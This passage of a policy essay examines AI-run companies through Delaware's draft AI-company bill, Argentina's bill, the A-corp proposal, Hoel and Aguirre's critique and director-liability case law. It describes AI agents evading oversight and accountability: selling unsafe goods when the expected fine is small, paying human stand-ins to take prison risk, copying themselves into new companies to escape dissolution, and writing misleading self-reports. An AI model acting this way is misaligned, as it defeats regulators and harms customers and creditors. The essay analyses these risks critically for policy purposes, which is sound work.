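The draft gives the representative no duty to watch the AI, read its log or keep the company solvent. Nor does the representative owe the AIC the duties of loyalty and care that the member owes it. So the cousin would risk less in this role than as the sole director of a UK company, and nothing limits how many AICs one person can represent. The draft lists thirty days without an AI agent among the possible grounds for dissolving an AIC, but doesn't list the absence of a human representative. The only human who must be regularly present anywhere is an officer or manager at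 the registered agent's office.

The member's own duties may also be hard to enforce, because only the member can start a lawsuit in the AIC's name. If Lamp Holdings neglected the shop, Lamp Holdings would have to decide to sue itself. Creditors can enforce the capital contributions, and a receiver might be able to pursue other claims once the company was closing down.

If the member is a corporation, its human directors have the usual duties to that corporation, including some oversight of what it owns. An LLC need not have any such person. The member could be one of two LLCs that own each other, since the draft bars only AICs from owning AICs and doesn't address who owns the member. Federal tax law might still require the AIC to identify a human, because it would presumably need an EIN and therefore a human responsible party, and a state bill can't change that.

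The trial's application process would catch some of this. Applicants must prove that they and the planned AIC are adequately capitalized, disclose the criminal and regulatory history of their key personnel, and swear that they can shut the AI agent down. The committee can reject applicants or impose conditions, so it might turn away a founder with an empty holding company and an inattentive cousin as its representative. However, Patibanda-Sanchez told the June meeting that the state wants to move AICs from the sandbox into permanent law if the trial goes well. Lawmakers would then have to decide whether to keep this screening. Without it, a company could much more easily meet the formal requirements with an owner who has no money and a representative who has no role.

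### The dispute over the draft

The bill is behind schedule. In the original resolution, legislators asked the AI commission for comprehensive legislation by January 2026, according to Delaware News, the state's news service. The draft appeared in June, and Clark (2026) still described it as a proposal on 1 December in *Delaware Wants to Let AI Run Companies*. State representative Cyndie Romer, who sits on the sandbox subcommittee, told Spotlight Delaware that legislators would not consider it until 2027. Because the bill imposes a tax and fees, it needs the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house.

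On 26 October, James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, requesting documents on safety assessments and on industry's part in the plan. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that Comer warned the inquiry could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI initiatives. Meyer's office replied only that it was reviewing the letter. The sponsors' earlier article addresses part of Comer's concern by stressing that criminal and consumer-protection law would apply in full and that officials could suspend an AIC or have it dissolved.

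Comer's question about industry is fair. Nay's company, Norm Ai, leads the partnership developing the framework for companies to take part. Nay's co-author, Patibanda-Sanchez, would chair the committee that admits applicants, appoint two of its ten voting members, and set the minimum capital. None of this is hidden, and someone has to run the trial. But no one could appeal the committee's admission decisions, so its independence matters more than usual.

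Delaware also has a financial interest. Patibanda-Sanchez said that a successful new type of company would be a "huge benefit" to state revenue, about a third of which already comes from company taxes and fees. LoPucki had predicted this kind of motive. The sums would start small, though. Delaware would need 20,000 AICs paying $1,000 a year each to raise $20 million, about 1% of the more than $2 billion it now collects from companies.

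Quinn points to the trial's secrecy. Records that applicants and participants give to the regulators would be exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law. Officials could share them with other agencies, including federal and foreign ones, but a journalist could not demand an AIC's report on a failed test. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez call the trial a way to pilot AI commerce "in daylight", and point to the disclosures that each AIC must make to the businesses it deals with. Those disclosures would help a hotel about to order lamps from an AIC, but would do little for outsiders who wanted to know how often AICs had failed. The committee would have to publish a final report within six months of the last test, but interim reports would be optional.

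The strongest disagreement is over the liability shield. Andrew Baker, a law professor at UC Berkeley, told the Financial Times that the shield seemed too generous and that its justification was underdeveloped. By contrast, Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, reports that Ann Lipton questioned on the Business Law Prof Blog whether an AIC would give its owners the intended protection. Jenkins objects that nobody should want to protect the owners of a dangerous AI.

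John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the corporate lawyer who was the bill's main drafter, replies that the shield works like any LLC's. This is a reasonable answer to Baker, because the founder of an AI-run LLC already has such a shield without having to meet a capital test, but it doesn't answer Lipton. The conflict between the protection from debts and the duty to keep adding capital gives some support to the doubt that the shield would hold, at least for members with money, who are the ones likely to need it.

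Zeberkiewicz also told Spotlight Delaware that an AIC could do anything a company can do. When asked whether that included running a small nuclear power plant, he chuckled and said "fair enough", but doubted any company would try.

### Argentina's "non-human corporation"

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, would go further than Delaware. Mentat's *The human-optional corporation* summarises a Financial Times article in which Milei proposed a company run by AI agents or robots, with no human shareholder, owner or director required. Some places already register businesses that are largely governed by software. Wyoming, for example, accepts decentralized autonomous organizations, whose members make decisions through programs on a blockchain, as LLCs. Mentat argues that these older forms still assume a human is involved somewhere, while Milei would deliberately remove the human. The proposal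 fits his policy of attracting AI businesses with light regulation.

Argentina's 2026 bill is less radical than the article. It would make shareholders optional but require a human legal representative, and the promoter who sets up the corporation would have unlimited liability at formation.

Unlimited liability is a heavier burden than anything in the Delaware draft, and might make people careful about what they launch. But it applies when the AI has done the least. If an agent started to defraud customers in its third year, the promoter's liability would already have ended when the company was formed, whereas Delaware's member has duties for as long as the company exists.

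The representative resembles the nominee directors whom ICIJ investigated, except that a corporation without shareholders has no owner to replace a representative who steals. Someone else would need that power, and if the AI had it, the AI would choose the one human who was supposed to answer for the AI.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues more broadly against treating AI systems as legal persons. He says corporations have been persons only as a legal fiction, because humans made their decisions. If an AI that can decide for itself became a legal person, the fiction would come close to reality, and the AI could own property, sue and lobby. This worry applies more to a corporation without shareholders than to an AIC, whose member can replace the agent or dissolve the company at any time. It still applies to an AIC if the member never uses those powers.

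### The A-corp

The law professors Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein have proposed the "Algorithmic Corporation", or A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would run. Its main purpose is to let people identify which AI did something, because they need to know that before they can hold anyone liable.

Registering the AI manager is difficult because the lamp shop's agent might run as forty copies at once, and its supplier might replace the underlying model overnight. A hotel that paid a deposit for lamps that never arrived would gain little from learning which copy took the order, especially if that copy no longer existed.

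The proposal distinguishes "thin" from "thick" identity. Thin identity links an AI's actions to the humans who made or used it. The A-corp would provide this link by having a human owner on record. The hotel's contract and payment would be with the A-corp, whatever software was running that day.

Thick identity means dividing AI agents into separate, lasting units with stable and coherent goals. The three scholars think the law needs this because it will sometimes have to influence agents directly, when their owners cannot control them. A fine, for instance, can deter only something that lasts long enough to lose the money and cares about losing it. They expect A-corps to sort agents into such units without a regulator's help. An A-corp would own the money and computing power that its AIs need, so the AIs in charge would have a reason to share control only with others whose goals fit their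 own.

The argument from ownership is the more convincing of the two. It extends a familiar feature of company law, that a company stays the same when its staff change, to software, which changes much faster. But it works only when an AI acts through its A-corp, and an agent could hide by using an anonymous cryptocurrency wallet instead. A recorded owner could also be a nominee. The prediction that AIs will organise themselves depends on how future agents behave, particularly whether they value resources and can judge each other's goals, and nobody has yet tested it with real companies.

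The schemes differ most in how much the remaining human could lose:

| Scheme | Human it keeps | What that human risks |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware AIC during the trial | The representative of a member that is itself a company | Perjury or damages over filings they sign; no liability for the AIC's debts as representative |
| Delaware AIC with an individual as member, if it became permanent law | The owner | Required capital; also the AIC's liabilities after fraud, wilful violations or business outside its purpose |
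| Argentina's bill | A legal representative, and a promoter at the start | Unlimited liability at formation, for the promoter |
| A-corp | The owner | At least the money invested |

Registration would also be voluntary in Delaware, because the draft doesn't stop anyone from letting an AI run an ordinary LLC. The founder of the lamp shop could keep the LLC, tell nobody about the agent, and have much the same protection from the shop's debts as an AIC would give, without the capital test, the committee's scrutiny or the $1,000 annual tax. Founders with something to hide would presumably do this. Delaware could make registration compulsory after the trial, but officials would then need a way to find the AI-run companies that had not registered. Critics such as Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre would still want a human with real control over each AI-run company.

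## The view that every company needs a human with real control

Some critics of the Delaware plan also oppose the present rules. They think a name on a form is too little and an openly registered AI manager is too dangerous, so they want every company to have a human who really controls it. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) presents this position most fully. Erik Hoel is a neuroscientist, and Anthony Aguirre is a physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against legal personhood for AI.

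Hoel and Aguirre begin their discussion of companies with an old legal distinction between humans, who have rights because of what they are, and companies, which have rights because this makes practical affairs easier. They trace the idea to Pope Innocent IV, whose commentary of 1250 explained how a monastery could have rights without a soul. An AI agent that negotiates and pays bills might seem an obvious candidate for rights of this practical kind.

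The objection is that companies have gained many more rights since then, including the right to spend money on elections. Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, argues that an AI running a company "inherits all those rights too". This is slightly imprecise, because the rights still belong to the company, and the lamp shop's founder could replace an agent that started donating to politicians. But in a company with no human owner or manager, nobody could overrule the agent, so it would make little practical difference that the rights belonged to the company.

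### Nobody to send to prison

Hoel and Aguirre call a company run by AI a "machine corporation", or M-corp. Markovic (2026) reports their argument in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*. They argue that the worst penalty an M-corp can face is a fine or dissolution. It can therefore break a rule whenever the expected profit is larger than the expected fine, while the people running a competing company also have to consider prison.

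Suppose the lamp shop could save $300,000 by selling lamps that fail a fire test, with a 10% chance that inspectors find out and fine it $1 million. The expected fine is $100,000, so the shop would gain $200,000 on average by selling the lamps. A human shopkeeper who also faced a 10% chance of prison would probably not sell them.

Legislators could raise the fine to more than $3 million, which in theory would cancel the expected gain. But a company can't pay more than it has. If the shop has only $500,000 when the inspectors arrive, the expected cost of a fine is at most $50,000, however large the fine is. So the threat of prison matters most for companies with little money, and where that threat is absent, a capital requirement like Delaware's would replace some of the lost deterrence.

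The argument assumes an agent that cares only about profit. Developers train their models to refuse some illegal requests, and an agent that refused to sell the lamps would behave better than a greedy shopkeeper. But that training is imperfect. The Future of Life Institute's *Should AIs be people too* notes that even Argentina's president, Javier Milei, concedes that letting AIs use independent judgement in unpredictable settings "entails real risks". Prison is an imperfect deterrent too. The people who leased the SP Trading arms plane were presumably human, and nobody prosecuted them.

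Hoel and Aguirre also expect prosecutors to struggle to find evidence. A company's guilt often depends on what its employees intended, and the evidence of an M-corp's intentions would be in reasoning logs that might run to millions or billions of documents. Markovic adds that some developers are training models to reason in formats that humans find harder to read. The Delaware draft presumes that an agent intends the foreseeable results of its acts, which would spare a claimant much of the search through these logs, but that presumption would be harder to justify in a criminal trial.

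Salib and Goldstein (2026), two of the scholars behind the A-corp, draw nearly the opposite conclusion about what makes AI dangerous. They argue that if AIs have no rights, humans and AIs will each do best by disabling the other side first, even though the conflict would harm both. If AIs could make contracts and own property, they say, AIs would gain from continued trade and have something to lose by fighting. Hoel replies in effect that a right is a freedom from control, so granting AIs any rights gives up some control over them. The disagreement depends on whether an AI with property would settle for trade or use its wealth to get more power, and neither side has much evidence about that yet.

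### Companies that copy themselves

Dissolution is also a weak threat if the business can carry on under another name. Hoel and Aguirre imagine thousands of M-corps that trade in the US or the EU but register in the Marshall Islands, which already accepts decentralized autonomous organizations. When regulators pursue one company, the group challenges them in court, moves whatever assets it can to sister companies, and forms new companies to hold them. Markovic compares this to a Sybil attack, in which one computer user pretends to be many, though here each identity would be a real company with the right to sue.

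*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) takes a calmer view. It argues that an off-switch for AI-run corporations already exists because governments can dissolve the corporations they create. This is right as far as rights are concerned, since a company has no claim to exist that resembles a human's right to life. But dissolving a company leaves its software running. If Delaware dissolved the lamp shop, copies of the agent could be selling to the same hotels for a new company the next day. Delaware also cannot dissolve a company that the Marshall Islands created, although American authorities could try to stop it from trading in the US.

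Human owners also abandon companies and start new ones, and courts can often reverse transfers meant to cheat creditors. Courts can also disqualify a human from directing the next company, but that wouldn't work on software.

However, copying a company is much slower than copying software. Each new UK company needs a verified human director, and each new US company usually needs an EIN. At the published limit of one EIN per person per business day, one human would take about 12 years to get EINs for 3,000 companies. The IRS has enforced that limit badly, and companies that use only cryptocurrency may avoid some of these checks. Still, even a human who controls nothing can slow the group down. Hoel and Aguirre's argument tends to obscure this advantage of the existing rules.

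### What the proposal asks for

Markovic says that Hoel and Aguirre think a country should let a company register or trade there only if an identifiable human really controls it and answers for its conduct. This is stricter than the UK rule, under which a company's only human director can be outvoted on every decision. It is closer to the US tax definition of a responsible party, but adds liability.

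This view has the same ambiguity as the tax definition. If the founder's unused power to switch off the agent counts as real control, the lamp shop already complies. If the founder has to use that power, lawmakers must say how often and for which decisions.

Hoel and Aguirre also propose a national registry in which each AI agent has an identifier, like a license plate, that links it to a human supervisor. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, describe a more elaborate registry. They note that current technical standards can show that an agent exists and had permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it. Their system would attach each agent to an identified legal person and check its actions against legal rules as it works. But a legal person can be a company, so an investigator using this registry could find the lamp shop's LLC but not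 the founder's name. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that participants outside the system are one of its limits, and they have not yet tested it empirically.

Hoel and Aguirre admit that they haven't worked out how to stop people from taking money to act as the accountable human. Nominees have been cheap and plentiful for decades, so this is a serious gap. It affects some of their proposals much more than others:

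| Proposal | If the human is a paid stand-in |
|---|---|
| A human with real control and responsibility | Prosecutors have someone to punish, but that person doesn't make the decisions |
| A registry linking agents to supervisors | It still identifies agents, and could reveal one person "supervising" thousands |
| Stricter international banking standards | They fail if banks accept the stand-in's name |
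| A ban on AI reasoning that humans can't read | Unaffected |
| More liability for developers of opaque agents | Unaffected |

Stand-ins weaken the argument about prison most. Prison deters a human manager because the person who makes the decision might go to jail for it. If an agent makes the decision and a stand-in takes the risk, the threat of prison only adds the stand-in's fee to the company's expenses. In the example of the unsafe lamps, the agent could pay a stand-in $100,000 to accept the one-in-ten chance of prison, and the shop would still be $100,000 ahead. The stand-in might refuse or call the police, but only if they knew what the shop was selling.

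Hoel and Aguirre could answer that their rule, unlike the UK's rule on human directors, would make the arrangement itself unlawful. A prosecutor would need to prove only that the named human lacked control, not that the company had cheated anyone. That would be an improvement, but it would help only after someone had noticed the company.

### Who the beneficial owner would be

The stricter banking standards would have to come from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets the rules against money laundering. Hoel and Aguirre suggest that it could update them to cut M-corps off from banks. Under the Task Force's current standard on customer checks, a bank looks for a company's beneficial owner by asking these questions in order:

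1. Which humans have a controlling ownership interest? Countries often set the threshold at 25%.
2. If no human does, or the bank doubts that the owners are really in control, which humans control the company by other means?
3. If the bank still finds nobody, which human is the senior managing official?

For the lamp shop, the bank can stop at the first question because the founder owns everything. It may never learn that an agent makes the decisions. If it has doubts and goes on to the second question, it still can't name the agent, because the answer must be a human.

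The third question produces a name even when no human controls the company. Suppose two LLCs own each other, follow an AI agent's instructions, and have hired the founder's cousin as president. The bank finds no human owner or controller, so it records the cousin and can then open the account. The Task Force doesn't treat the cousin as the beneficial owner, and includes this step only so that banks can complete their checks when they can't identify one.

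Removing the last step would cause trouble for honest businesses. A bakery owned equally by five siblings may have no single controller, but it still needs a bank account. A narrower reform would let a bank accept the senior official only if the company could show that its ownership was divided among real people, which the bakery could do and the two LLCs could not.

Andres Knobel, who leads the Tax Justice Network's research on beneficial ownership, would change the definition of a beneficial owner. In *When AI runs a company, who is the beneficial owner?*, he treats several uses of AI as old problems in a new form. A human who uses AI to invent a false director is doing much the same thing as someone who uses a nominee. Two companies that own each other are also familiar, and a human usually still runs their bank accounts and signs their contracts. A human who designs a program to buy gold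 below a set price remains in control, because the human chose the rule.

Knobel's hard case is an AI that makes decisions its own developers can't predict or explain. A founder who has no technical knowledge and only paid for the service has no real influence over those decisions, so Knobel thinks it would be unreasonable to call the founder the beneficial owner based on control. The law could still name the founder as the owner. But if someone tells an open-source AI to make money and the AI forms a company by itself, that person may not own any of it.

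Knobel proposes counting any human who benefits from the company, especially financially. Colombia already considers benefits such as the right to receive dividends. Registrars would need to collect details of the company's assets, bank accounts and payments, as well as a passport. Knobel also suggests that a beneficiary could be liable for harm the company causes, which would mean rethinking limited liability.

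A stand-in is much harder to use under this definition than under one based on control. Someone can lend their name for a small fee, but if investigators follow the profits, the hidden owner must either give up the profits or appear in the payment records. The definition would need limits, because a broad reading covers the shop's landlord, its delivery drivers, and even a nominee who receives only a fee. It would also cover the child beneficiary whom the IRS excludes from its own definition. And it would cover nobody if the agent spent all the profits on computing power, the case that worries Hoel and Aguirre most.

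### Laws against AI personhood and AI officers

Some American legislators have tried to settle the matter by declaring that an AI is not a person. Hoel and Aguirre count at least four states that prohibit AI personhood. Idaho and Utah are among them, and their short statutes also deny personhood to animals and inanimate objects. The idea is popular. The Future of Life Institute cites a June 2026 poll in which 77% of registered voters said AI should always be a tool under human control, and 11% said advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood.

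Ohio's House Bill 469, as introduced in 2025, goes further. It would bar AI systems from serving as directors, officers or managers of a company, void any such appointment, and prevent AI systems from owning property. The ban would change little for directors, since an AI can't legally be one anyway. It would matter more for officers and LLC managers, who often don't legally have to be human, and it would rule out an Ohio version of Delaware's AIC.

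None of this would affect the lamp shop. The LLC is the legal person, and the founder is its member. The agent decides what the LLC does, but it doesn't hold an office, own any lamps or claim to be a person. Markovic makes the same point about M-corps, which can be ordinary companies run by software. If the shop were a corporation with the cousin as president, the cousin could approve all the agent's recommendations without breaking a ban on AI officers.

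A law that forbade companies from following an AI's decisions would also apply to airlines that let software set their fares, so legislators would have to specify which decisions a human must make, and how carefully. The British rule on shadow directors wouldn't solve this problem, because it can apply to a founder who gives the orders but not to an AI agent, which isn't a legal person.

California takes a different approach. Markovic describes a state law, AB 316, in force since January 2026, that bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from using the defense that the AI caused the harm on its own. The law applies whatever title the agent has. But it only removes that defense, so a hotel damaged by a faulty lamp would still need a legal ground for suing the founder or the cousin as well as the shop.

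## Whether a person who signs without deciding can be held liable

A hotel that sued the lamp shop's director over a faulty lamp would probably find no earlier case about a director who had left everything to an AI, but it would find several about directors who left everything to a son, a brother or a paying client. If courts regularly make such directors pay, the person who signs is accountable after all, and a nominee who charges $90 is charging far too little for the risk.

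### Three directors' cases

The harshest result came in the New Jersey Supreme Court's *Francis v. United Jersey Bank* (1981). Pritchard & Baird was a family firm that arranged reinsurance, by which insurance companies share their risks. It passed premiums and claims between insurers, so much of the money in its account belonged to clients. Lillian Pritchard sat on the board with her husband and two sons, and after her husband died in 1973 she was the largest shareholder, with 48%. From 1970 the sons took larger and larger sums from the account and recorded them as "loans". The firm went bankrupt in 1975.

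Pritchard did not know about this and had almost nothing to do with the business, according to *The Story of Francis v. United Jersey Bank* (Kesten and Kraakman, 2025). She was elderly and ill, drank heavily, and had joined the board to oblige her husband. The trial court nevertheless entered a judgment of about $10.36 million plus interest against her estate, including about $9.87 million for negligently letting her sons take the money. The state's Supreme Court agreed that she had been negligent. According to LexPlug's study guide *Francis v. United Jersey Bank*, the rule is that a director must have a basic understanding of the business, keep informed about what it does, and know its financial position.

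This case strongly supports the view that the office itself creates liability. But the firm held its clients' money in trust, which made the duty to protect it unusually clear, and the sons had recorded what they took, so a director who asked for the accounts could have discovered the withdrawals. Pritchard had also died before the trial, so the judgment could affect what her heirs received but not her behaviour.

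The English case involved a professional director, Phil Crowshaw, who lived on Sark. In January 1999 the High Court in Manchester banned him from acting as a director of any UK company, almost certainly in the case that lawyers cite as *Official Receiver v Vass*. The ban followed the failure of a car hire firm, Oldham Vehicle Contracts, with debts of £570,000. Piggott (1999) reports in *Stamping out the Sark Lark* that Crowshaw also held posts in 1,312 other UK companies at the time, and in 3,378 companies in all, each of which paid between £50 and £400 for his name. At £50 each, the total would be £168,900.

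Crowshaw had broken no law by taking on so many directorships. The courts condemned him for ignoring the responsibilities that came with them, and he offered no defence. Guernsey's High Court also banned him that June, but he lost only five posts as a result. Piggott reports that he was thought to remain a director of more than 2,000 companies in Dublin and the Isle of Man. Still, the first ban ended his British business, and it did not require proof that he had joined in anyone's fraud.

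### The Weavering directors

The third case is closest to the cousin's position, and the courts disagreed about it. The Weavering Macro Fixed Income Fund was a Cayman Islands investment fund run from London by Magnus Peterson. Its stock exchange listing required at least two independent directors. Peterson chose his younger brother and their stepfather, who was about 79, and neither took a fee. In *Weavering Macro Fixed Income Fund Limited v Peterson and Ekstrom* (2011), the judge in the Grand Court of the Cayman Islands found it hard to avoid the conclusion that Peterson wanted to meet the minimum legal requirement without having a real board.

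For almost six years the two directors signed what Peterson gave them. They resolved to appoint one audit firm and learned only later that the fund had a different one. The fund's administrator, the outside firm that kept its accounts, asked what they wanted its reports to cover, but there is no evidence that they replied. In December 2008 the stepfather signed minutes of two board meetings that never took place.

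Meanwhile, Peterson was hiding the fund's losses behind fictitious contracts with another company, Weavering Capital Fund (WCF), which had almost no assets. By the end of 2008 these contracts had a reported value of $626.6 million, more than the whole fund was supposed to be worth. The stepfather was a director of WCF and the brother had been one until 2006, and both believed it was dormant. The administrator's report that autumn named WCF as the other party to the contracts, so reading it would have shown them that something was badly wrong.

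The judge ruled that directors may not "assume the posture of automatons" and ordered the two men to pay $111 million. The court based that figure on what would have happened if they had done their job. They would have read the report in early November 2008, called in lawyers and stopped paying investors who wanted to leave. Instead the fund paid out about $141.6 million over the next few months, at least $111 million more than those investors' shares were really worth.

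The directors relied on the fund's articles, which protected them from liability except for "wilful neglect or default". The judge reasoned that they knew they had a duty to supervise and did nothing, so their neglect must have been intentional. He thought the clause was meant to protect directors who do their "incompetent best", and these two had not tried.

The Cayman Islands Court of Appeal reversed the result in *Peterson and Ekstrom v Weavering Macro Fixed Income Fund Ltd* (2015). The judges agreed that the directors had plainly breached their duty and that being unpaid was no excuse. But they held that neglect is wilful only if the director knows it is a breach of duty, or suspects that it may be and carries on anyway. The liquidators had not proved either, so the two men owed nothing.

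This gives directors an odd incentive to stay ignorant of their duties. A director who sincerely believes that signing is the whole job is better protected than one who has read a guide to directors' duties and ignored it. A cousin who thought the lamp shop's agent was too good to need checking might also be protected.

The outcome also depended on where Peterson had set up the fund. Collas Crill's *Cayman Islands Court of Appeal Untangles Directors in the Case of Weavering*, a law firm's commentary, explains that legislation in England, Jersey and Guernsey makes clauses of this kind unenforceable. Directors of an English company who behaved the same way might well have had to pay. Delaware law is in between. A company's charter can excuse directors for carelessness but not for bad faith, and courts there find bad faith if directors make no attempt to set up a system for reporting problems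 to the board, or knowingly ignore the one they have.

### The people behind the director

UK law can also apply to people who run a company without being registered as its directors. If the cousin habitually followed the founder's instructions, the founder could be a shadow director, though giving professional advice alone does not make someone one. A de facto director acts as a director without a valid appointment. Robert Walker said in the 1999 Court of Appeal case *Re Kaytech International plc* that the two ideas overlap, because both involve a claim that someone had "real influence" over how the company was governed.

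Liability depends much more on what a person did than on their title, according to the summary of *Revenue and Customs Commissioners v Holland* in the New Law Journal's *Company law* (2009). Courts look at all the circumstances, including whether the company presented the person as a director or the person claimed to be one. The New Law Journal's *Company* (2011), discussing *Mumtaz Properties*, explains that such people are liable because they were in a position to protect creditors and should have done so.

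The Holland case also showed that a person who makes a company's decisions can avoid liability as a de facto director by acting through another company that serves as its director. Holland ran 42 companies through a corporate director, of which he was a director. In 2010 the UK Supreme Court decided by three votes to two that he was not a de facto director of the 42, because everything he had done was part of his job at the corporate director.

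If the cousin follows the lamp shop agent's instructions every day, the agent does what a shadow director does. But it can't be one, because it isn't a legal person. Changing the definition to include it would achieve little, because a court couldn't collect money from the agent or usefully ban it.

A claimant would therefore have to show that a human was giving orders through the agent. This might be possible if the founder wrote the agent's goals and changed them whenever the results were disappointing, because the agent's orders would then be the founder's. It would be much harder if the founder had not looked at the shop for a year and had never given any instruction about the lamps that caught fire. The firm that supplied the AI model would be even less likely to qualify, because it doesn't direct this company. As the agent decides more for itself, the doctrine covers fewer people, and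 eventually the cousin may be the only one left to sue.

According to the law firm Dorsey (2013), British ministers considered requiring directors to tell Companies House if they had permanently handed over all responsibility for managing a company to "another individual", or making such a handover an offence. One objection, published on Mondaq, a site for law firms' articles, was that English law doesn't recognise nominee directors, because a director must exercise independent judgement and can't be a "mere cipher". Parliament included neither rule in the 2015 Act. The disclosure rule would not have covered a director who handed everything to an AI, unless a court treated the AI as a tool of some individual.

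### Unpaid payroll taxes

Under one American tax rule, a title is neither necessary nor sufficient to make someone liable. Employers withhold income tax and the employee's share of Social Security and Medicare contributions from wages, and hold the money for the government until they pay it over. If a company spends the money instead, the IRS can use section 6672 of the Internal Revenue Code to collect a penalty equal to the full missing amount from individuals. If the lamp shop withheld $40,000 from its staff and spent it on stock, one person could owe the full $40,000. The penalty doesn't cover the employer's own share of the contributions.

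The IRS has to show that the individual was a "responsible person", meaning someone with real authority over which bills the company pays, and that they acted wilfully. Someone who knows the tax is unpaid and pays other creditors first has acted wilfully, even without a bad motive. Courts also treat reckless disregard of an obvious risk that the company isn't paying the tax as wilful.

In *Vinick v. United States* (2000), a federal appeals court in Boston held that the treasurer and part-owner of a company called Jefferson Bronze was not liable for the penalty. He had authority to sign the company's cheques, but the court found this authority only technical because he took no part in running the company from day to day and had no real say in which creditors it paid.

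The appeals court in New Orleans reached the opposite result in *Howard v. United States* (1983). Howard was also a treasurer who could sign cheques, and the company's president had ordered him not to pay the taxes. The court held him liable because he could have signed a cheque to the IRS, even though the president would probably have fired him for it. Howard was a director and worked in the business, so the case doesn't make every authorised signer liable, but someone with actual power to pay can't avoid liability because a superior ordered him not to.

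If orders from a human boss are no excuse, a recommendation from an AI agent is unlikely to be one. A cousin who signs the shop's payments, learns that the payroll tax is overdue and follows the agent's advice to pay the lamp supplier first would look much like Howard. A cousin who has the title of president but no access to the bank account, because the agent makes every payment itself, would look more like Vinick. For payroll tax, then, a person is safer from liability the less their role involves, which is nearly the reverse of the rule in *Francis*, where Pritchard's distance from the business did not protect her.

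The IRS can assess this penalty without first winning a lawsuit, which is an advantage over most claims against directors. However, the penalty protects only one creditor, and it would not apply in an AI-run company that had no employees.

### A director who adopts every recommendation

Suppose the cousin starts reviewing the agent's proposals but approves all 400 of them over the next year. A court would look at what the cousin did before approving them, because the approval rate alone would not prove a breach of duty.

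The rules that would apply in Britain come from a case about the 1995 collapse of Barings, a London bank, and the Grand Court adopted them in *Weavering*. Like the Model Act, they let directors delegate work but require them to keep supervising it. How much supervision is enough depends on the facts, including the director's role. In *Westmid Packing*, another English case that the Grand Court followed, the judge allowed delegation short of "total abrogation of responsibility".

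At Barings, a trader in Singapore, Nick Leeson, both made trades and worked in the office that checked them, against the advice of the bank's internal auditors. This let him report large profits while he was losing money. If the lamp shop's agent runs the shop and also writes the only reports on how it is doing, the cousin has the same problem as Barings. Reading every report would be better than reading none, but a careful director would also compare some of them with the bank statements or ask an outside accountant to do so.

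*Weavering* gives a fair idea of how little hands-on work a part-time director must do. The two men had to understand the fund's results, satisfy themselves that the manager was keeping to its investment limits, and check that the firms serving the fund were between them doing every necessary job. The Grand Court did not expect them to supervise trades. For the lamp shop, this might mean that the cousin could leave prices and stock to the agent but should know whether the shop was solvent, whether it was selling only the goods it was supposed to, and whether anyone was testing the lamps for safety.

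According to Freshfields, German lawyers extend to AI the ISION decision, a ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice on boards that rely on human experts. Under that approach, the board should choose the system carefully, give it a clear task, check that its answer is plausible, and then make its own assessment. Directors must also understand enough about the system to question its results and reject them if necessary. A director who has no power to refuse, or doesn't know when to, would fail this test even after reading every document in full.

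Legal scholars are still working out how courts would apply such standards. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that the duty to act in a company's best interests is flexible enough to cover decisions about AI but is rarely enforced, and that few scholars have paid much attention to what adopting AI means for directors' duties. It also notes that directors now use generative AI to get through board papers and write challenging questions for meetings. This could make the evidence harder to judge. Weavering's minutes were suspicious partly because they were so uniform, but an AI could give a passive director different intelligent questions every month.

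The table applies these cases to the cousin, on the assumption that the company's articles contain a clause like Weavering's.

| What the cousin does | Likely breach of duty? | Does the clause protect them? |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the reports, checks some against other records, then approves everything | No | They probably don't need it |
| Signs everything unread and believes that is enough | Yes | Yes in the Cayman Islands, no in England |
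| Signs everything unread and suspects that is not enough | Yes | No |

### California's AB 316

A signer who breached a duty might still argue that the AI caused the harm by itself. Bizcommunity's *King V and the Companies Act*, a South African commentary, warns directors that they can't simply blame the "AI adviser". California law (AB 316) denies this defence to anyone who developed, modified or used the AI.

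The law does not remove other defences, so defendants can still argue that their own conduct didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault. If one of the shop's lamps set fire to a Californian hotel, the cousin could not simply answer that the agent had chosen the lamp. But the cousin could argue, perhaps correctly, that a reasonable director would have had no reason to suspect that model.

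It is also unclear whether the cousin "used" the AI. The company did, and the founder probably did by switching it on. A director who approved each recommendation would find it harder to deny using the AI than one who never logged in, so the more active director may again be more exposed to liability. Still, AB 316 bars an excuse that would otherwise become more persuasive as agents become more independent.

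### What a judgment is worth

Someone who wins a case against a passive director may not be able to collect the money. The stepfather in *Weavering* was 85 when he gave evidence and had long been retired, so he probably couldn't pay his share of $111 million. A nominee with no savings can pay almost nothing, however large the judgment. Disqualification works better against such people, at least in the country that imposes it.

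Clauses like Weavering's are common and are a further obstacle. Conyers' *Gross Negligence Revisited* (2019), another law firm's commentary, reports that in Cayman fund cases these clauses typically require a claimant to prove wilful neglect or default, or gross negligence.

Causation may become the hardest thing to prove in a case about AI. Pritchard's sons had entered their "loans" in the books, and the Weavering report named a company its readers knew was dormant. In both cases, a director who read the documents would have seen the problem. If an AI agent's error is buried in a million log entries, or its reports are wrong but convincing, even a diligent director might have missed it. In that case, an inattentive director would have breached a duty, but the breach would not have caused the loss.

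A passive director can be convicted of some crimes, but is harder to convict of others. Crowshaw was convicted of five offences under the Unsolicited Goods and Services Act over the conduct of another of his companies, even though he knew nothing about what it had done. Fraud normally requires dishonesty, so prosecutors would struggle to convict a director who had only failed to check what the company was doing.

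Most of these cases also came after the companies had failed. Pritchard & Baird was bankrupt and the Weavering fund was in liquidation before anyone sued the directors. Sixteen of Crowshaw's companies had gone into some form of liquidation before the case that ended his British career. Officials can sometimes act earlier. In the 2006 case described in Maitland Chambers' *Secretary of State for Trade & Industry v Hall & Nuttall*, the court pointed out that a minister who thought a company was abusing mass directorships could ask for it to be wound up in the public interest, and then seek to disqualify its directors. The court banned one man for four years.

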